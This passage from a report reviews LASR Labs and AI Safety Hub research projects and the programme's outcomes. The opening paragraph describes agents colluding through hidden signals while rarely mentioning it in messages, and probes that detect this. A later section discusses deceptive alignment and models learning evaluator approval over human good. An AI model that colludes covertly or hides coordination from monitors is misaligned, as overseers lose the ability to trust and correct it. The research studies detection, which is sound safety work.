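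Rose and colleagues also tried to detect collusion from the agents' internal activity, using probes like those in Schoots's project but trained with labels. They trained the probes on committee discussions and tested them on blackjack games in which agents passed each other hidden signals. On each of four open models, the best method scored at least 0.99 out of 1. The probes transferred only partly to settings where agents colluded without being told to. Monitoring the agents' messages would be little help there, since in one of these settings the agents openly mentioned their coordination in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes.

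### Two rules that earn the same reward

Cirstea's team studied a single model that could earn its reward in two ways. Cruz and colleagues took a version of GPT-2 trained on film reviews and fine-tuned it to continue the opening of a review. The model earned reward for writing positive text if the prompt contained a *target feature*, and for writing negative text if it didn't. A second AI model scored how positive the text was. Prompts could also contain a *spurious feature*, which often appeared alongside the target but didn't affect the reward.

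In one task, the target feature was a high rating at the start of the prompt, and the spurious feature was the word "review" after the rating. If the training prompts contain only "8/10 review:" and "3/10:", a model can earn full reward by relying on either the number or the word. The prompt "3/10 review:" shows which one the model relies on, because the correct continuation is negative but a model relying on the word will write a positive one.

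The team used the term *evidence*, or p, for the share of training prompts that had only the spurious feature. The rest were split equally between prompts with both features and those with neither. Prompts with only the target feature, such as "8/10:", were used only for testing.

*Extractability* is how easily a model can detect a feature before fine-tuning. Cruz and colleagues measured it by minimum description length, the number of bits needed to tell someone who already has the texts which of them contain the feature. The faster a classifier trained on the model's representations learns to detect the feature, the fewer bits are needed. In one task, the description length was 171 bits for a hyphen at the start of the prompt and 907 bits for whether the number of spaces was even or odd.

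The table shows four of the six tasks. A ratio below 1 means the spurious feature is easier to detect than the target. The last column gives the evidence needed for high reward on prompts with only the spurious feature.

| Target feature | Spurious feature | Bits for spurious ÷ bits for target | p needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of spaces | Hyphen at the start | 0.19 | 0.5 |
| High rating | The word "review" | 0.57 | 0.05 |
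| "Film" instead of "movie" | "A" at the start | 0.65 | 0.01 |
| Hyphen at the start | Even number of spaces | 5.64 | 0 |

Out of 24,576 training prompts, these shares are roughly 12,300, 1,200 and 250 counterexamples for the first three tasks. The model needed no counterexamples when the target was easy to detect.

The general pattern is fairly well supported. When training included no counterexamples and the target was relatively easy to detect, the model earned more reward on the prompts that separate the two rules. The same was true for GPT-2 Large, though the team reused the smaller model's extractability figures, and for a separate set of tasks about toxic text. A small model trained on strings of digits also needed more evidence when the target was harder to detect.

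The exact values of p are less reliable. The ratios for the rating and film tasks are close, at 0.57 and 0.65, each uncertain by about 0.05, so extractability alone may not explain a fivefold difference in the evidence needed. The result for the spaces task is also ambiguous. At p = 0.5, only a quarter of the training prompts call for positive text, so a model that always writes negative text is right on the other three quarters, including every prompt with only the spurious feature. Cruz and colleagues suggested that the model may have learned to do this, because its reward fell sharply on prompts with both features. If so, it had stopped using the hyphen without learning to use the spaces.

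Prompts with only the target feature gave mixed results for a similar reason. More evidence against the wrong rule clearly helped in the rating task, and the model did well from the start when the hyphen was the target. In most of the other tasks, the extra evidence did not seem to teach the model what to do when the target appeared alone. The model may have learned to treat the three kinds of training prompt as separate cases, or picked up a different feature.

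The team also excluded runs in which the model didn't earn high reward on prompts with neither feature, reasoning that training had not converged to a good policy. They argued that developers usually discard such models too. But the filter doesn't remove every failure, because a model that always writes negative text passes it easily.

### Does this make deceptive alignment less likely?

The project was motivated by deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training because doing so serves some other goal. A commenter on AI Safety Hub's post found the result encouraging. The commenter argued that language models learn about human values from ordinary text before fine-tuning gives them goals, so they are more likely to pursue those values and less likely to be deceptive.

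The experiments support one step of this argument, that fine-tuning tends to build on what a model can already detect easily. They don't show that human values are easy to detect, or easier than the alternatives. The features tested were hyphens, spaces, ratings and single words, and the largest model was GPT-2 Large. The same bias could also be harmful. "What the evaluator will approve of" and "what is good for people" coincide on most training examples, so if the first were easier to detect, a model would tend to learn that instead of the second. Ward's models had learned something like evaluator approval.

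AI Safety Hub also cautioned that the experiments used little fine-tuning compared with the original training, and that more could teach a model undesirable concepts, such as deception or knowledge of its own training process, that were not easy to extract at the start. The result is at most weak evidence for the commenter's view. A better test would compare how easily a large model detects human values with how easily it detects evaluators' approval, and then fine-tune it on examples where the two conflict.

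## What did the organisers say they learned, and does the later record bear it out?

The organisers wrote much less about running Labs than about its research. In 2022 they reported that student projects could work with about one hour of an expert's time a week. In 2023 they said they had met their aim of getting people started in AI safety research, and that the quality of the work had surprised them. The later record supports the claim about quality fairly well, since workshops and a conference accepted papers from four of the five teams. It is much weaker evidence that Labs changed anyone's career, because there is no published comparison with similar people who did not take part.

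### One hour a week

The first lesson dates from September 2022, when the founders of the Oxford student group described their methods in *Establishing Oxford's AI Safety Student Group*. They wrote that Labs seemed effective for both developing students and producing research, and took about an hour of the supervisor's time each week. They thought this particularly valuable if a shortage of mentors was holding the field back. At that rate, a researcher with three free hours a week could supervise three teams, or about 12 students.

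Most of their other lessons were about recruitment. The founders found that outreach aimed at people interested in AI reached a much larger technical audience than outreach aimed at people interested in effective altruism. They reported that, on average, 69% of people at their talks had a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. They gave no such figures for Labs and did not state the number of projects. An organiser commenting on the forum as Wilkin1234 added that the projects had worked well for students "later in the pipeline" and could show less confident students that they were able to contribute.

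In a note later added to the top of the post, the founders say they no longer endorse everything in it and have changed their objectives and thinking significantly. They also made the longer document behind the post private. They did not specify which conclusions they had dropped, so it is unclear whether they still stand by the one-hour claim. According to a footnote, they were already reconsidering their objective of increasing the number and quality of technical people pursuing careers in AI safety research, so they may have changed their minds about the group's purpose rather than about whether Labs worked.

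The 2023 round can't settle the matter, because the supervisors' hours are unknown. It also took much more of participants' time than the student group's projects, which in at least one year required about five hours a week for eight weeks. A full-time participant in 2023 would have worked that many hours in the first week. A participant in the 2024 round praised a supervisor who was "very hands-on", which suggests that at least one team got more than light supervision, although the quote comes from a testimonial in an advertisement for the programme.

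### The verdict on 2023

In a two-sentence assessment of the 2023 round, AI Safety Hub wrote that its original motivation was "to empower people to start working on AI safety research" and that the organisers felt they had achieved this. They were also "pleasantly surprised" by the quality of the work the teams produced in 12 weeks.

The first claim is almost certainly true, but the aim was easy to meet because anyone who completes a safety project has started working on safety research, at least for a summer. The organisers set no target for how many people should continue. Whether the second claim is true depends on what they had expected, which they did not describe.

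The summary post contains no application numbers, drop-out figures, participant survey, costs or account of failures. It is unclear whether the 22 people it names are everyone who started or only those who finished. The closest public figure for cost is the £37,359 grant in Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety Hub Safety Labs*, which may not have paid for this round. AI Safety Hub explained that it had chosen to keep the post short, and it invited questions by e-mail. It was also looking for supervisors and organisers for 2024, so it evidently thought the programme worth repeating.

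No fuller retrospective seems to be public. Griffin's LessWrong posts run to April 2026 and include research, the summary post and two calls for applicants to later rounds, but no review of Labs. Joe Hardie is co-director of Arcadia Impact, the London organisation that runs LASR Labs, and the LASR Labs posts under his name are also calls for applicants. No retrospective by Karbing has turned up either. In 2026 Andrew Draganov and Hardie's co-director, Erin Robertson, published *Learnings from starting an AI safety research team*, but its lessons are about hiring and running a new team at Arcadia Impact.

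### What changed in London

Without a retrospective, the best clues to what the organisers learned are the changes they made. The table compares the 2023 round with three later ones.

| Round | Length | Attendance | Team size | Support for participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | 12 weeks | Part-time or full-time | 3–5 | No pay |
| Summer 2024 | 12 weeks, including one for choosing projects | Full-time in London | 4 | Travel expenses and weekday meals |
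| Spring 2025 | 13 weeks, including one for choosing projects | Full-time in London | 3–4 | £11,000, food and travel |
| Winter 2027 | 13 weeks, including one for choosing projects | Full-time in London | 3–4 | £15,000, food and flights |

Griffin helped to run the 2024 round, so at least one of its organisers had direct experience of 2023. But none of the calls for applicants describes a change as a response to a problem in 2023.

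The organisers gave their fullest explanation for the week set aside for choosing projects. In summer 2024, participants were to spend the first week assessing about 12 possible projects and then say which they preferred. LASR Labs reasoned that the ability to pick promising projects is essential to useful safety research but often takes many years to develop. Participants in 2023 also had some choice, since LASR Labs said they all got one of their top-rated projects.

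In October 2024, LASR Labs announced an extra week, a "week 0" before the research began, and moved this existing exercise into it. This gave teams 12 weeks for their papers instead of 11. The number of projects to assess fell from about 12 to "a handful". Perhaps the organisers had found 11 weeks too short and 12 projects too many, but they did not say so.

Paying participants was probably not a lesson from 2023, because the organisers had wanted to do so before then. In June 2022 the Long-Term Future Fund awarded Karbing $60,000 for paid internships in which Oxford students would try supervised safety research. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) listed the award in *April 2023*, a report on the fund's grants, and wrote that the fund had become more selective at the end of 2022 because less money was available for such projects. AI Safety Hub blamed funding constraints for the lack of pay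 in 2023, so the later stipends probably reflect better funding more than a change of mind.

At £11,000 each, stipends for 22 people would have cost £242,000, about six and a half times the early Open Philanthropy grant. The stipend was still £11,000 in the call for summer 2026. It rises to £15,000 for winter 2027, an increase from about £850 to £1,150 a week.

The benefits LASR Labs advertises partly explain the move to full-time work. In its call for winter 2027, it advertised the rigour that a full-time team of three or four people makes possible. It has long advertised that team members hold each other to account, and it has also pointed to the other safety organisations that share its London office. These are reasons for the present design, but they don't show that part-time work had failed.

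The intake changed too. Open Philanthropy had described the original programme as one for students. By October 2024, Robertson (2024), in the notice *LASR Labs* on a mailing list for women in machine learning, was looking for people with about two years' experience in a relevant postgraduate programme or industry job. The organisers asked for at least some machine learning experience in that year's calls, and for machine learning engineering experience in the call for summer 2025. Because the programme was also choosing stronger applicants, it is hard to credit the later results to its design.

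### Four papers out of five

In April 2024 LASR Labs reported that four of the five 2023 groups had got papers into workshops or conferences. The papers support this: Skalse's team had one at ICLR, three other teams had workshop papers, and Ward's team was the exception.

Later rounds did at least as well. In its call for summer 2025, LASR Labs reported that NeurIPS workshops had accepted all five of its 2024 papers. In its winter 2027 call, it mentioned three papers at the main NeurIPS conference in 2025 and a best paper award at a workshop of another large conference.

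The rise from four accepted papers to five doesn't show whether the programme improved. If every team had an 80% chance of acceptance, all five would succeed about a third of the time. The main-conference papers are better evidence that the standard rose, but by then the programme had changed in several ways, with pay, more experienced participants, and supervisors from Google DeepMind and the British government's AI Security Institute. Comparisons with 2023 will become even harder because LASR Labs now also offers guidance on automating research.

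The first published feedback from participants is also from 2024. On average, they rated their likelihood of recommending the programme at 9.25 out of 10. The net promoter score, the percentage who answered 9 or 10 minus the percentage who answered 6 or below, was +75. LASR Labs did not give the number of respondents. The scores suggest that participants in London were very satisfied, but they can't replace the missing survey of 2023, when the programme was unpaid and partly part-time.

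### Where the participants went

The most specific information about careers after the 2023 round came in April 2024, when LASR Labs reported that three alumni were working at the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) and one on OpenAI's team for evaluating dangerous capabilities. Those four are 18% of the 22 participants. LASR Labs also said that several others were still working with their supervisors or doing safety research in PhD programmes. They can't be included in the percentage, because LASR Labs didn't say how many there were and some may have started their PhDs before Labs.

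The clearest individual case is Felix Hofstätter of Ward's team. LASR Labs now lists Hofstätter among its recent supervisors, affiliated with Apollo, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. The field is short of supervisors, so it is valuable for a participant to become one within about three years. But this is one person out of 22, and the others might have had very different careers.

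The broadest claim is that 90% of alumni from previous cohorts have gone on to work in AI safety or security. LASR Labs made this claim in its call for summer 2026 and repeated it in August in its call for winter 2027. Neither call gives the number of alumni or how many replied, or defines work in the field. The phrase "have gone on to work" could also include people who have since left.

Missing replies alone could make a large difference. If 70 of 100 alumni answered a survey and 63 of those had worked in the field, the programme could report 90%. The true share could be anywhere from 63% to 93%, depending on how many of the 30 who did not answer had also worked in the field.

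The figure also pools all the cohorts, and most of the alumni are from the later, paid rounds. If 22 of those 100 alumni were from 2023 and exactly ten of the 100 had never worked in AI safety, the share of 2023 alumni who had worked in it could be anywhere from 55% (12 of 22, if all ten were from 2023) to 100% (if none were).

Some of the jobs are also at organisations connected to the programme. Arcadia Impact, which runs LASR, brought in Draganov to help with a funding application while he was a participant, and he now leads research on its new team. The list of employers also includes Arcadia Impact's main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). These are real jobs in AI safety, but they are weaker evidence of what unconnected employers think of the training.

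### Why the figures don't measure the programme's effect

Even a complete and accurate count of alumni would leave out half of what is needed. For the people who took part, the effect on careers is

effect = share who work in AI safety − share who would have done so without the programme

If the first share is 90% and the second is 60%, the programme added 30 percentage points. If the second is 85%, the programme added five. LASR Labs has published a figure for the first share, but the second can only be estimated.

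The second share is probably high. Hardie told Gergő Gaspar, who interviews people building the AI safety field, that one recent round had attracted about 500 applications. If it had five teams of four, it took about 4% of applicants. LASR Labs chose participants by their CVs, written answers, a coding test and an interview, much as an employer would. Hardie added that participants typically understood AI safety well already and were fairly motivated by it. Many of them might have found safety jobs anyway, or joined one of the similar programmes that LASR Labs recommends in its calls for applications. It is not known how selective the 2023 round was.

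Applicants who narrowly missed a place would make a useful comparison group, because they had similar skills and motivation and the organisers already have their test results. Even if many of them joined a rival programme, the comparison would show what LASR Labs adds to the opportunities people already have. The organisers would need to combine several rounds, because one would be too small. If 18 of 20 participants and 14 of 20 near-miss applicants ended up in the field, the 20-percentage-point gap could easily be due to chance.

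A count of jobs can also understate the effect, because it doesn't show whether someone who would have entered the field anyway did so a year earlier, or did better research after working closely with a supervisor.

The figures are still evidence of feasibility, which examples can show without a comparison group. Four teams of early-career researchers, most of whom had one supervisor and no pay, wrote papers that outside reviewers accepted. The participants may have been unusually able, which limits how far others can expect the same result, and some teams may have kept working after the twelve weeks. But the 2024 round repeated the success with new participants, which makes it unlikely that 2023 was a fluke and supports the organisers' favourable view of the work.

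### A fuller account of the same summer

Other programmes published more about their 2023 rounds. MATS, a larger mentorship programme, had 60 scholars and 15 mentors that summer and set out to evaluate its impact (MATS, 2023). PIBBSS, which brings researchers from fields such as neuroscience and law into AI safety, was closer to Labs in size, with 18 fellows and 11 mentors. Its organisers, Nora Ammann and Dušan Nešić, reviewed the round in *Retrospective* (2024).

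Their review includes several things that are missing for Labs. They reported that running the fellowship took the equivalent of about one and a half full-time staff. They listed what they had changed since 2022 and why they thought it had helped. For example, fellows now wrote three reports on their plans and progress, which the organisers believed had increased the amount and quality of research. They also quoted surveys of fellows and mentors, listed the fellows' projects, and noted that one fellow had submitted no written work.

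The review also bears on the claim about one hour a week. A handful of fellows worked without a mentor, and Ammann and Nešić thought this had essentially worked well and could ease the shortage of mentors. One mentor reported an excellent result with "very little effort from me". But the typical fellow had finished or was finishing a PhD, and the organisers let fellows work alone only when there was enough evidence that they could. Students on their first safety project may well need more help.

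Ammann and Nešić believed they had done better than in 2022 at bringing in people who would not otherwise have moved into AI risk research. This is their own judgement, as they had no comparison group either. It is more plausible for PIBBSS than it would be for LASR Labs, because the people they mentioned included an assistant professor of law, who is less likely to have already been heading for an AI safety job than a programmer who has taken a course on the subject.
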